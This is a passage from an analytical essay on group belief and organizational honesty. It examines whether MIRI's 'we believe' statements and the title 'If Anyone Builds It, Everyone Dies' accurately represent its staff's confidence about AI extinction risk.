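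Liam Kofi Bright, of the London School of Economics, questioned whether sincerity is the right thing to test for. He imagined a company with a biased way of handling evidence, and a trickster, Anansi, who makes its members sincerely believe the results. Bright thinks the company's methods would be as bad as before, and that regulators should care about the methods. Another participant, Kian Mintz-Woo, objected that belief matters to blame, as it does in criminal law. A lawmaker listening to MIRI has reason to care about both methods and belief. She should ask how MIRI reached its view, but if she can't check the reasoning herself, the weight she gives its warning will depend largely on whether informed people really believe it.

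### What the people in charge believe

An organization might instead believe whatever the people with authority to decide for it believe. A thought experiment in *Critical Notice*, Ball's review of Lackey's book on groups, supports this view. In one case, a company's chief executive believes some claim and a junior employee rejects it. In the other, the two have swapped jobs, but the people and their beliefs are the same. Ball thinks the company might believe the claim only in the first case, although a head count would give the same result in both. He also suspects that influence is a matter of degree, in which case there may be no sharp line between members whose beliefs count and those whose beliefs don't.

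In 2022 Bensinger described MIRI in similar terms. Yudkowsky had published an April Fool's post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity", and some readers could not tell how much of it was serious. Bensinger replied by listing possible meanings of the title and marking each true or false. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed his reply. According to one statement he marked true, a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, "adjusted for org decision-making weight", thought humanity's chance of success was very low and would make decisions accordingly. He marked it false that MIRI would require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity", because it did not dictate their p(doom). He also denied that MIRI was making pessimism part of its identity and would refuse to become more hopeful if things improved.

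Bensinger's formula counts only the research leadership, and gives some leaders more weight than others. It also requires only a plurality, which can be less than half. If three leaders hold different views and have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the decision-making weight, the first leader's view wins even though 60 per cent of the weight is against it. Bensinger did not name the leaders, give their weights or put a number on "very low". Even so, his sentence is more informative than a bare "we believe", because it is clearly about the leaders and not the whole staff.

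Ball describes another case that doesn't fit the authority account. An organization has a written policy for a rare situation. The policy's author has left and none of the current members has a view, but they will look the policy up and follow it if the situation arises. Ball suggests that the organization may already believe what is written in the policy, because the policy is ready to guide its actions. If he is right, MIRI might still count as believing its 2024 strategy after all its leaders had changed their minds, until somebody rewrote the document. That might be a reasonable way to describe an office procedure, but it would be a bad way to understand a warning about human extinction, which interests governments only if somebody still believes it.

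### What members believe, and why

Lackey's own proposal, the Group Agent Account, brings the members' beliefs back in. As Dunn, in *The Epistemology of Groups*, sets it out, a group believes a claim if and only if it meets two conditions:

- a significant percentage of its operative members believe the claim;
- their reasons for believing it, when put together, are not substantively incoherent.

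The condition about belief resolves the case of the tobacco company. Its directors believe that smoking is harmful, so a vote by them cannot make the company believe that smoking is safe.

To show why reasons matter, Lackey imagines a university department that unanimously thinks candidate C is the best person to hire. Half of the members want the department to thrive and think C is the best researcher and teacher. The other half want to destroy it and think C is the worst. If the department learns that C is an excellent teacher, it is unclear whether its supposed belief has gained or lost support. The two halves also cannot use the belief to plan together, because they want C for opposite purposes. Lackey concludes that the department has no group belief about C.

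Dunn objects that Lackey's argument would rule out many ordinary group beliefs. He imagines national security advisers who agree that a foreign country is stable. Some rely mainly on economic indicators and others on political ones. Their reasons are compatible, so by her definition the advisers believe it as a group. But if the economy gets worse while politics stays calm, it is again unclear whether the group should give up its belief, and the advisers would want different contingency plans.

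MIRI could have the same difficulty. If some of its leaders expected catastrophe because AI would improve too suddenly for anyone to learn from weaker systems, and the rest expected it because companies would cut corners during years of gradual progress, evidence of gradual progress would reassure only the first group. Harms says that he, Yudkowsky and Soares share at least one reason, their long and fruitless search for solutions, so MIRI's leaders probably meet the condition about reasons. Whether MIRI meets the condition about belief is less clear, because Lackey gives no number for a "significant percentage" and because people at MIRI have mostly said how likely they think catastrophe is.

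### Combining five credences into one

An organization could avoid the question of who counts as a believer by combining its members' credences into a single number, a method called *opinion pooling*. The five MIRI answers to Bensinger's 2021 question about deployers' intentions were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Their mean is 80 per cent and their median is 70 per cent.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds for a credence p are p ÷ (1 − p), so 96 per cent becomes 0.96 ÷ 0.04, or 24 to 1. The five answers become odds of about 1.94, 2.33, 2.33, 24 and 49. Their product is about 12,429, and the fifth root of that is about 6.59. Odds of 6.59 to 1 correspond to a probability of 6.59 ÷ 7.59, or about 87 per cent.

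This is higher than the mean because odds stretch out the top of the scale. The answers 96 and 98 are two points apart, but the odds for 98 are about twice as high. The geometric rule also gives the same result whether people pool before or after seeing new evidence. If all five see something that halves their odds, the pooled odds halve too. With the mean, the order matters, because halving everyone's odds and then averaging gives 69 per cent, while averaging first and then halving the odds gives 67.

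The drawback of the geometric pool is that one very confident person has a lot of influence on it. If the respondent who answered 98 per cent had answered 99.9, the mean would have risen by less than half a point and the median not at all, but the geometric pool would have risen from 87 to 92 per cent. If anyone had claimed certainty, the pool would have risen to 100.

A statement that "MIRI's credence is 80 per cent" would report a number that none of the five respondents gave, and the same is true of 87 per cent. A head count avoids this problem but needs a threshold at which a credence counts as a belief. All five respondents believe the claim if the threshold is 50 per cent (more likely than not), but only two do if it is 95 per cent (nearly certain).

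Bensinger's formula would also give some people more weight than others. The respondents are anonymous and nobody outside MIRI can tell which of them, if any, were leaders, so the unequal weights in this table are invented. In one column, the two most pessimistic people share 70 per cent of the weight equally, and the remaining three share 30 per cent. In the other column, the three least pessimistic people share 90 per cent, and the remaining two share 10 per cent.

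| | Equal weights | Most weight on the two highest answers (invented) | Most weight on the three lowest answers (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80% | 88.5% | 71.5% |
| Median | 70% | 96% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 87% | 94% | 74% |
| Share of the weight held by people above 95% | 40% | 70% | 10% |

How much weight each person's belief gets matters at least as much as the choice of rule. If the two most pessimistic people held most of the decision-making power, near certainty would be the view of a weighted majority. It would become a fringe view if most of that power moved to the other three, even if nobody changed their mind.

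### When majorities accept the premises but not the conclusion

Voting can also go wrong when a conclusion depends on several premises. Suppose three staff members consider whether a company will soon build superhuman AI and fail to align it. They agree that this will happen if and only if two premises are true: a company will build superhuman AI soon, and present methods will fail to align it.

| | It will be built soon | Present methods will fail to align it | Both, so disaster is near |
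|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no voting rule can treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike and still guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

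One solution is to have members vote only on the premises and to count the group as believing whatever follows from the premises they accept. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) paraphrases Lackey's statement of this *premise-based* account. The three staff members meet its conditions, so their group believes that disaster is near, although only Ana does. Voting on the conclusion gives the opposite result.

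Lackey also applies her objection about lies to the premise-based account, because a group could keep changing its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn replies that nothing in the account allows this. If a group's charter fixes the rule in advance and members vote as they really believe, the group cannot choose its beliefs to suit itself. This is a good reply for groups with such a charter, but neither of MIRI's 2024 strategy documents describes a rule for settling what MIRI believes. A writer could therefore count votes on the premises when that produced a stronger statement, and votes on the conclusion when it didn't.

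The same difficulty arises with credences instead of votes. Suppose each "yes" in the table stands for a credence of 90 per cent and each "no" for 20 per cent, and each person treats the two premises as independent. Ana then puts the conclusion at 81 per cent, and Ben and Chloe each put it at 18 per cent, so the average across all three is 39 per cent. But the average credence in each premise is about 67 per cent, and multiplying those two averages gives 44 per cent.

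MIRI may well have people like Ben and Chloe, judging by the outlier in its timing poll and the reports of more optimistic colleagues. But the poll and the 2021 survey were separate, and neither covered both premises. Most of MIRI's researchers could expect AGI soon, and most could expect alignment to fail, without most of them expecting both.

### Which account makes MIRI's statements true

In his 2022 statement, Bensinger specified whose beliefs he was describing. Under the authority account, which weights leaders by their influence, the statement is true if he described those leaders' beliefs correctly.

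In the January 2024 update, Bourgon appealed to the slogan "keep your identity small" and wrote that if an old "stereotypical" MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it. Under the joint acceptance account, this may conflict with the confident "we believe" of the strategy that followed in May. If people at MIRI had jointly accepted only a loose set of intuitions in January, somebody must have accepted much more on MIRI's behalf by May. Under the authority account, the two don't conflict, because leaders can hold a specific belief with great confidence and still be willing to drop it.

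MIRI's hiring makes dropping it harder. Duleba chose first recruits who already shared MIRI's perspective and hoped to train later ones in it. An organization that hires this way gradually fills with people who agree with it, so a head count will show growing support for its view even without new evidence. Lackey complains that joint acceptance lets a group choose its beliefs at a meeting, but accounts based on members' beliefs, including her own, let an organization do something similar more slowly by choosing its members.

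In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that "we now believe" an extinction-level catastrophe is "extremely likely" unless governments mount an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. We can't tell from the 2021 answers whether most of the staff believed this. The answers were three years old, concerned lost value rather than extinction, and did not assume that governments would fail to act. The last difference can have a large effect. Someone who put the overall risk at 70 per cent, and saw a 25 per cent chance of a suspension that removed the danger, would put the risk without a suspension at 0.70 ÷ 0.75, or 93 per cent, and could agree with the update. But people at MIRI had little hope of a suspension in 2021, so the two figures were probably closer together for most of the five respondents.

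If "we" means MIRI's leaders, the update was probably true, given what Soares and Yudkowsky have said and written elsewhere. The same holds on Lackey's account if they and Bourgon are the only operative members, but if the research staff are operative members too, it is unclear whether the update was true. On the joint acceptance account, the update is true as long as the leaders adopted it, so this account is the least useful for a reader who wants to know what anyone at MIRI thinks.

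The May strategy used "we believe" for claims about politics as well as about the danger of AI, and the phrase is less clearly accurate for the political claims. Thiergart had already dissented from MIRI's theory of how change happens, and according to Howe, the communications staff disagreed about it among themselves. So when Duleba wrote that "we believe" pragmatic political speech won't get the job done, that may not have been what most of her own team believed.

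## When an organization's statement is honest

A "we believe" statement can be false without being a lie. Duleba may have misjudged what her team thought, or she may have been writing for leaders who did hold the view. Whether her sentence was honest depends on who was making the statement, what it conveyed to readers and what the people behind it believed.

### How an organization makes a statement

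In Lackey's account, a *group assertion* is a statement that a group makes either jointly or through a spokesperson. Members assert something jointly when they coordinate to convey it, as two scientists do when they write a paper together. A *spokesperson* is someone with the authority to make statements that count as the group's own, such as a chief executive, a press officer or a hired lawyer.

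Lackey thinks spokespersons can speak for a group without consulting it first, provided they have authority over the subject, and Hormio (2022) agrees in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*. The group then asserts whatever the spokesperson says, even if every member protests. Lackey takes this as a reason to choose spokespersons carefully, but Hormio replies that employees often have no say in who speaks for them.

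A spokesperson's authority can depend on more than the subject being discussed. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) gives the example of a company lawyer who may speak freely as long as she does not contradict the company's earlier statements. Marsili also uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the person who utters some words, the person who composes them and the one who is responsible for them. A spokesperson always utters the statement and sometimes composes it, but the group is responsible for it.

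MIRI staff also distinguish their own views from official statements. In the discussion below the communications strategy, one staff member wrote that their tweets were not official statements, because they did not usually show colleagues the tweets first and did not assume that everyone at MIRI agreed. Another reply included a warning that its writer did not speak for Soares or Yudkowsky. Duleba hoped that by the end of 2024 her new writers would be "freely able to write on behalf of MIRI without getting important things wrong", so that MIRI would no longer depend on a few key people.

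### Lies, misleading statements, bullshit and silence

An organization can leave its audience with a false belief in several ways:

- A *group lie* is a statement that a group makes with intent to deceive while the group itself does not believe it. Volkswagen built a device to cheat emissions tests and then denied having cheated.
- A *misleading statement* is not a lie but still leads its audience to a false belief. Marsili imagines a company, Nicotella, that finds out its e-cigarettes can explode and advertises, truthfully, that the smoke is safe.
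- *Bullshit* is a statement made without caring whether it is true. In an example of Lackey's, the managers of an oil company announce that the chemicals they are spraying on a spill are harmless, though they have no idea and never check.
- Silence involves no statement at all. MIRI's communications strategy did not mention that its authors thought the plan would probably fail. When a reader objected, the reply from MIRI's side was that the January update, which the strategy linked to, had said so clearly.

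Marsili uses Nicotella as an objection to Lackey. Lackey holds that a group asserts whatever its spokesperson reasonably intends to convey on its behalf. Nicotella intends to convey that its e-cigarettes are safe, so on her account it has asserted this, and lied. Marsili holds that a group asserts a claim only if it explicitly presents the claim as true and takes responsibility for it, which means it has to give reasons if challenged and may be blamed if the claim is false. Nicotella never explicitly said that its e-cigarettes were safe, so he thinks it misled the public without lying.

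The same difference could arise with "we believe". Suppose MIRI knew that some of its researchers had doubts, and used the phrase to make readers think that all of them were nearly certain of catastrophe. On Lackey's account this would be a lie, and on Marsili's it would only be misleading. Either way, readers would end up with the same false belief, so a lawmaker has little reason to care which account is right.

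Lackey also says that a group lies only if it believes its statement is false. Marsili thinks this is too narrow, because groups are often unsure whether what they say is true. In one of his examples, loosely based on real events, the US National Security Council concludes that Iraq probably has no weapons of mass destruction, buries the evidence and announces that Iraq has them. The council has not ruled the weapons out, but Marsili still calls this a lie, because the council is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

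By this test, a group that thinks catastrophe is 60 per cent likely could say flatly that it will happen without lying. Few listeners would guess that the group saw a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. So an organization can avoid lying and still fall well short of honesty. Marsili leaves open how to apply the test when members disagree about the probability, as they do at MIRI.

### When members disagree

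Hormio's paper is about groups in which some members sincerely believe a statement that others have good reason to reject. She proposes two conditions that an honest statement must meet if it comes from a highly organized group that claims expertise:

1. It does not conflict with the group's earlier statements, with what the group knows, or with the beliefs of the members responsible for the subject, unless the group can give a coherent reason.
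2. If the group arrived at its position by deliberating, it did so in good faith and used the best evidence it could get.

New evidence or admitting a past mistake can be a coherent reason for an organization to change its position. An organization can also honestly say something false if it has made a reasonable effort to find out whether it was true.

Hormio's main example is a fossil fuel company whose scientists report internally that climate science is sound. The directors sincerely think the science is a socialist ploy, and publish an advertisement calling it unreliable. Hormio says the company is lying. The directors are responsible for the company's response to climate change, but its scientists are responsible for assessing the science, and the directors cannot replace the scientists' finding with their own conviction. The company could accept the science in its advertisement and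 still argue that immediate action would cost too much.

Hormio reaches the same verdict about a real case from 2019, when the new head of the US Environmental Protection Agency played down climate change as an environmental crisis, contrary to years of the agency's own reports. She says the agency lied even if he believed what he said. This is less convincing than her verdict on the company, because ranking environmental problems is partly a judgment about priorities, and under her own distinction such judgments belong to the people in charge. It also seems odd to find an intention to deceive in a conflict between documents when nobody at the agency may have intended to deceive anyone.

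Even so, Hormio's distinction between assessing the danger and deciding how to respond is useful for MIRI. Its leaders can decide what to ask of governments. But the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone is a research claim, so the researchers' beliefs should count, as the scientists' do in Hormio's company example. The directors in that example overrode a finding, whereas no known report by MIRI's researchers contradicts its message. There is only evidence that their confidence varies, and Soares and Yudkowsky have done this research themselves. They could meet the first condition by explaining why MIRI should use their estimate rather than a colleague's lower one.

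The second condition is harder to check from outside. Hormio says a company would fail it by relying on the few experts whose answers suit its ideology. MIRI might fail it too if it chose its researchers partly for sharing its perspective, as it did with its first communications staff. Duleba's wish to keep arguing with technical critics counts in MIRI's favour, as long as MIRI changes its position when the critics are right.

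Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, worries that Lackey's account lets some groups escape blame. She imagines a drug company's spokesperson who has to say on the spot whether its opioid pill is safe when crushed. The spokesperson guesses that the company thinks so, and says yes. Because of confidential tests she could not have known about, most of the board believe the pill is unsafe. The company has asserted something it does not believe. But if a group can intend something only when its members do, the company did not intend to deceive anyone, because the board did not know she would say it. So on Lackey's definition it did not lie.

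That may be fair if the ignorance was an accident. Hyska then supposes that a scheming executive kept the spokesperson and the board uninformed so that nobody could accuse the company of lying. To call this a lie, Lackey would have to say that a group can intend something that few if any of its members are aware of. Lackey lets groups assert things without their members' knowledge because people can authorize someone else to speak for them, though not to believe or desire things for them. Hyska thinks people can't authorize someone else to form an intention for them either, so allowing group intentions of this kind would conflict with Lackey's reasoning.

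Marsili's definition avoids this problem because it does not require an intention to deceive. He imagines Volkswagen denying its directors' involvement after everyone has seen the proof, only because a legal loophole protects the directors as long as the company never admits it. He thinks this is a lie even though the company does not expect to fool anyone. But his definition also seems to count the drug company as lying when its spokesperson guessed wrong. It would be fairer to judge such a company by whether it corrects the statement once the board hears of it.

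Hyska also shows that on Lackey's account a group can be wrong about its own beliefs. If ten researchers each put the probability of catastrophe at 70 per cent but assume that the other nine are nearly certain, a press officer who asks each of them what the institute thinks will hear "nearly certain" ten times and publish a false "we believe" in good faith. There is no evidence that this has happened at MIRI, but Bensinger's failed prediction about safety researchers shows that insiders can misjudge their colleagues. An anonymous poll of MIRI's staff would show whether they have made this mistake about each other.

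### The defence of one voice

An organization that speaks with one voice despite internal disagreement can defend itself with a short argument:

1. An organization speaks for the people entitled to set its view.
2. Those people believe what it says.
3. So it speaks honestly.

Suppose an institute's three leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent and its thirty other staff, all researchers, put it at 70. The institute announces that catastrophe is nearly certain. If the leaders are entitled to set its view, both premises are true. But the first premise is easier to accept for a demand than for a forecast. Leaders can decide what their organization asks for, whereas people trust a research institute's forecast because they assume its researchers stand behind it. In this example, the researchers think survival is six times as likely as the leaders do (30 per cent against 5), and the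 average estimate of catastrophe across all 33 people is about 72 per cent. The institute could honestly say that its leaders are nearly certain, but the second premise would be false if it presented near certainty as its researchers' view.

A spokesperson may privately doubt her script. If the leaders wrote it and believe it, both premises hold, and the organization does not lie when she reads it out. She does not lie either, provided her listeners understand that she is speaking for the organization. But she would be lying if she answered from the script when an interviewer asked for her own view, or if she said "I am certain" to make the message more persuasive. Conversely, a tobacco company that knows cigarettes are dangerous lies when its spokesperson says they are safe, even if she sincerely believes it.

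MIRI's description of its own approach makes it harder to excuse a spokesperson who hides her doubts. In MIRI's strategy, Duleba called the approach direct, blunt and honest, and added that "we come across as exactly what we are". That would be untrue of a spokesperson who sounded certain while privately putting the risk at 60 per cent. She would also mislead lawmakers who cannot check MIRI's arguments and have to judge them by how convinced its people seem.

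In the third case, an organization's leaders write "we believe" and mean themselves, but readers take "we" to mean every researcher. The leaders are entitled to set the organization's view, and they believe it, but readers are left with a false belief about how many experts agree. The argument therefore fails without a further premise, that the audience can tell whose belief is being stated. If the leaders chose "we" to hide the disagreement, they misled people on purpose. If they never thought about it, they were careless, and they should correct the impression once they notice it. They can do this in a few words, as Duleba did when she began one of her replies by saying that she was speaking just about the communications team, not the rest of MIRI.

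In the fourth case, the public reads a book by two leaders as their institute's view. *Book Review*, in the AI publication Transformer, describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an attempt to explain why Yudkowsky, Soares "and their colleagues" at MIRI believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As authors, the two men are entitled to state their own view, and there is no reason to doubt that they believe what they wrote, so neither is being personally dishonest.

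On Marsili's account, MIRI asserts the book's claim only if someone with the authority to commit MIRI does so on its behalf, and the two authors' names on the cover don't show whether that happened. But MIRI's strategy had listed a short book for general audiences among its projects, and in December 2025 MIRI repeated the central claim as its own account of the big picture, so by then at the latest the claim was MIRI's as well as the authors'.

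Transformer goes further by attributing the belief to the colleagues themselves. Harms said the book was close to his own view, but nobody has published evidence that the whole staff holds the belief. Authors can prevent this kind of misreading by saying whose views a work represents. A former MIRI researcher, replying to a critic who had linked to one of his papers, wrote that it represented only his own views and his co-author's. A similar sentence in a bestseller would not weaken its argument, though it might make the book seem less authoritative.

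### Advocates, lawyers and witnesses

A defence lawyer can tell a jury that the evidence does not prove her client guilty while privately thinking that he is. Nobody takes her to be stating a personal belief, because the jurors know what her job is. A prosecutor argues the other side, and a judge can intervene if the defence lawyer breaks the rules. She may not lie about the facts, but she can choose the ones that help her client. If the argument for speaking with one voice were applied to her, it would not need its second premise, because the court does not expect her to believe in her case.

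If MIRI claimed this role, it would matter much less how confident its staff were in its position. A lawmaker would treat its warning as the best available case for a shutdown and look for someone to make the case against. Some lobbyists work this way, and it isn't dishonest if everyone knows they're doing it.

MIRI presents itself more as a witness than an advocate. When it says "We are simply telling the truth as we know it," it asks listeners to accept the message partly because the speakers believe it. Duleba also contrasts MIRI with people who engage in "kayfabe", a term for professional wrestlers' pretence that their staged fights are real. An organization that tells its audience it has given up pretence can't later excuse an overconfident statement as ordinary advocacy.

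A lawyer who changes her mind about a case can go on arguing it, but a witness who changes her mind should change her testimony. A MIRI staff member wrote that if they came to expect AI to waste most of the future's value without killing everyone, they would want MIRI to change its message, "even if that means sacrificing some punchiness". MIRI would then be acting as a witness should, but so far this is only a stated intention.

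One reader on LessWrong proposed a stricter test, under which honest speakers give people relevant information to help them make better decisions, and their stated reasons are their real ones. He pointed out that a clever arguer can avoid false statements, leave out nothing that would surprise the audience, and still pick the facts that lead people to the decision the arguer wants. Duleba told another reader that by persuasive material she meant valid, non-manipulative arguments about the points that most interest or concern MIRI's audience. That is compatible with the first reader's test but does not guarantee that MIRI would pass it, because someone can make only valid arguments and still leave out evidence against the conclusion.

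Duleba and the reader disagreed about leaving out scenarios in which an AI keeps some humans or scans of their brains. Duleba did not want to spend "weirdness points" (the limited patience audiences have for strange ideas) on them. The reader replied that, in her own strategy, she had rejected advice to save up credibility this way. On the substance, Duleba answered that audiences would not find these scenarios reassuring. If so, leaving them out does little harm. She couldn't say the same about leaving out the views of colleagues who think catastrophe is much less likely, because many lawmakers would find those views reassuring.

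### MIRI's complaint about other organizations

Duleba complained that many people at other organizations agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public, though she gave no names or numbers. A commenter on the strategy offered some support, saying that people in AI policy spend too much effort on statements that win them credit. In this commenter's experience, many American policymakers had heard that AI could help someone make biological weapons, but had not heard clear arguments about misaligned systems taking over.

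A MIRI employee who publicly claims more than he believes is less honest than someone elsewhere who claims less than she believes. Suppose two people write about whether superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Dana, at a policy group, privately puts the chance at 90 per cent and writes that such AI would be a serious risk. Eli, at MIRI, privately puts it at 70 per cent and writes that such AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Dana's readers will underestimate how worried she is, but she believes what she wrote, since anything with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone is a serious risk. Eli does not believe what he wrote, because he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it won't happen.

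Dana loses this advantage if she goes beyond understatement and says something she believes is false, such as telling a senator that voluntary testing will be enough when she thinks only a shutdown can prevent extinction. Duleba's phrase "the watered-down version of the message" could cover either understatement or this kind of falsehood, and Duleba's complaint is much more serious if she meant falsehood.

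There is no evidence that anyone at MIRI is in Eli's position. The staff member who said some colleagues held milder views did not expect those colleagues to make the bluntest claims. The same person would be uncomfortable making such claims if they saw even a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would leave humanity a small future of its own. If others at MIRI follow the same rule, MIRI's blunt statements are sincere.

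A colleague who stays silent has made no public statement that differs from his private view, so his case is not the reverse of Dana's. His position changes if he drafts or edits an unsigned page that says "we believe" catastrophe is nearly certain. He could reply that the page states MIRI's view and not his, but a researcher at a policy group could say the same about a cautious report her employer publishes after a compromise among its staff. If MIRI accepts this excuse from its own employees, it has to accept it from her too. Its complaint then applies only to people who understate their views when speaking for themselves.

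## What the sentence "everyone dies" claims

Eli wrote that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" kill everyone, so readers know roughly how sure he claims to be. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no such phrase. A MIRI employee who puts the danger at 70 per cent needs to know how much confidence the title expresses before he repeats it as his own view.

### How much confidence a flat statement expresses

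A *norm of assertion* is a rule for when someone may properly state something. The best known is the *knowledge norm*, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defended in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Under this norm, people may state only what they know. This would explain why listeners challenge a statement by asking "How do you know?", and why it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is."

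Lotteries provide another argument. Suppose the organizers have drawn one winner from a million tickets but not announced it. A woman tells her friend flatly, "Your ticket lost." The odds are 999,999 to 1 that she is right, but the friend could still complain on learning that she was going by the odds alone. If the knowledge norm is correct, even being very confident of something does not entitle a person to state it flatly. Yudkowsky and Soares could be 99 per cent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and still not know it.

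Other philosophers think this is too strict. Lackey thinks the statement only has to be reasonable to believe. In her example, a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds teaches it anyway, because she can see that the evidence supports it. Matthew Mandelkern and Kevin Dorst go further in *Assertion Is Weak* (2022), arguing that people only need to believe what they say, and that belief doesn't require much confidence. A football fan might answer "Brazil" when a friend asks who will win the World Cup, even though she gives Brazil a 30 per cent chance and every other team less.

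A flat prediction can therefore express anything from a best guess to knowledge, and listeners have to judge from the setting which is meant. The fan's friend knows that nobody can foresee the result. When a research institute tells a lawmaker that everyone will die, she will assume that its findings support much more than a best guess.

A hedge changes what would make a claim wrong. Someone who says it will probably rain can still have been right if the day stays dry, as long as the evidence favoured rain. But "probably" covers everything from just over 50 per cent to nearly 100, so it would badly understate 97 per cent confidence. "Might" is weaker still, since it is true of a 5 per cent chance. "Almost certainly" would suit someone who is 97 per cent confident but would be too strong for someone who is 70 per cent confident.

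### What the "if" changes

The title predicts that everyone will die only if somebody builds superintelligence. Critics sometimes miss this condition. Harlan Stewart complained in an interview with Shapira that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had defined "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable. Stewart said that if he believed that, he "would just be relaxing". Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) that the first word of his title is "if" and that nobody has to build superintelligence.

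In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Suppose a sceptic sees a 5 per cent chance that anyone builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies if someone does. The chance that someone builds it and people survive is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent. By the logician's rule she is 96 per cent confident in the title, which is absurd, because she thinks people would probably survive superintelligence being built. A better measure of her confidence is the probability she gives to everyone dying if someone builds it, which is 20 per cent.

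Readers can't infer this conditional probability from someone's overall forecast. One person might give a 50 per cent chance that companies build superintelligence and a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies if they do. Another might reverse the two figures. Both put the overall risk at 45 per cent, but only the first comes close to agreeing with the title.

Stewart put the overall chance at 60 to 90 per cent, and the chance of disaster from a superintelligence built with current techniques at probably over 90 per cent. If the overall figure is 75 per cent, the midpoint of his range, and by "disaster" he meant everyone dying, then the chance that someone builds a superintelligence with current techniques, multiplied by at least 0.9, can't exceed 0.75. That chance is therefore at most 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 83 per cent.

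If current techniques are the only route to catastrophe, the chance is also at least 75 per cent. It would be exactly 75 per cent if everyone were certain to die once somebody built it. If there are other routes, such as a superintelligence built with better but still inadequate methods, the chance could be lower.

With the figures at 83 and 90 per cent, Stewart's 25 per cent chance of survival has two parts. About 17 points come from nobody building superintelligence this way, and about 8 from people surviving although somebody does. This fits what he said about the source of his optimism. Soares also told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg that most of his hope lay in humanity backing off, according to Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*

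A low overall figure may therefore reflect hope that nobody builds superintelligence, so it does not by itself show disagreement with the title. To learn whether staff disagree with the book, interviewers would have to ask separately how likely it is that anyone builds superintelligence, and few have.

The title also leaves out the book's condition about current techniques and understanding, which is the gap Shlegeris complained about. MIRI does not believe the title without that condition, because it wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Readers have to infer, with no explanation on the cover, that "it" means superintelligence built roughly as companies would build it now.

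### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about their own confidence

Yudkowsky and Soares state the book's central claim without a hedge, but they admit doubt about other things. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they treat the arrival date of superintelligence as hard to predict and its consequences as easier. Soares also expressed uncertainty about timing in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast. He said that for all anyone knew, AI could cross a critical threshold that year or take ten years.

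The authors hedge about the date but not about the deaths, so readers will conclude that the authors have little doubt about the deaths. The authors also insist that they are not exaggerating, which makes it hard to read the sentence as a figure of speech.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the book's online supplement, says the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink a vial of poison. Nobody would think the shout dishonest for ignoring the chance that a brilliant doctor might invent an unprecedented cure that leaves the friend alive but paralysed. The page concedes very little, since it still calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

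Soares offered a different comparison in an August 2026 interview, which Exame published in Portuguese that September. He asked people to read the title more like "if our bus goes over that cliff, we're going to die". A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but it is common sense to stop the bus before arguing about exact probabilities. The reporter summarized Soares as treating the title as a common-sense warning, not a certainty.

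The bus sounds a little more hopeful than the poison, since hitting a tree is more ordinary luck than finding a miracle cure and might leave the passengers unhurt. But Soares gave no number, and both comparisons are compatible with a credence of 95 per cent or more. In the interview with Greenberg, before the book came out, he was worried about the opposite misunderstanding. People kept hearing him say that there was a tiny risk worth attention, and he pointed out that the book's title does not mention "a Tiny Chance". He said it would be "very surprising" if superhuman AI went well.

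In these comparisons, people can leave out a hedge without misleading anyone. Passengers know roughly what happens to buses that go over cliffs, so they can add "almost certainly" for themselves. Nobody has seen anyone build a superintelligence, so a reader of the title has to rely on the authors to say how likely it is that everyone would die and what might prevent it.

Soares's advice to stop the bus first also does not show how sure he is, because a passenger who put the chance of dying at only 20 per cent would want the driver to brake too.

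### Whether an interview can repair a title

Far more people will see the title on a cover, a bestseller list or a headline than will read the book. The American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, repeats the claim. According to Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the British edition has a milder subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The publisher's description adds that it is not too late to change course.

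The disclaimer about certainty is harder to find. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the book stands on its own and that the supplement is "not designed to be read end-to-end". They offer it to readers with a specific question, so someone who assumes they are completely certain has no reason to look there. The bus comparison appeared a year after the book, in an interview that most of the book's English-speaking readers will never see.

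There is some evidence of how professional readers understood the title. Semafor's technology editor called the book "unambiguously titled" in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025). Jon Bateman, who hosted the Carnegie podcast, told Soares that "you don't hide the ball with the title". Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with the book, restored the hedge in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, where he explained that "dies" means that "probably everyone on the planet literally dies".

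Clara Collier read the whole book before reviewing it for the magazine Asterisk. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she still took the book's authors to be arguing for "the absolute certainty of AI doom". That is a stronger claim than the supplement's, but her reading is understandable, because in the book they say that everyone will die and deny that they are exaggerating.

These are only a few journalists and bloggers, and there may be no survey of how the public understands the title. Some people who see the book in a shop will assume that a publisher chose the title to sell copies, and will give it little weight. They may then underestimate how sure the authors are.

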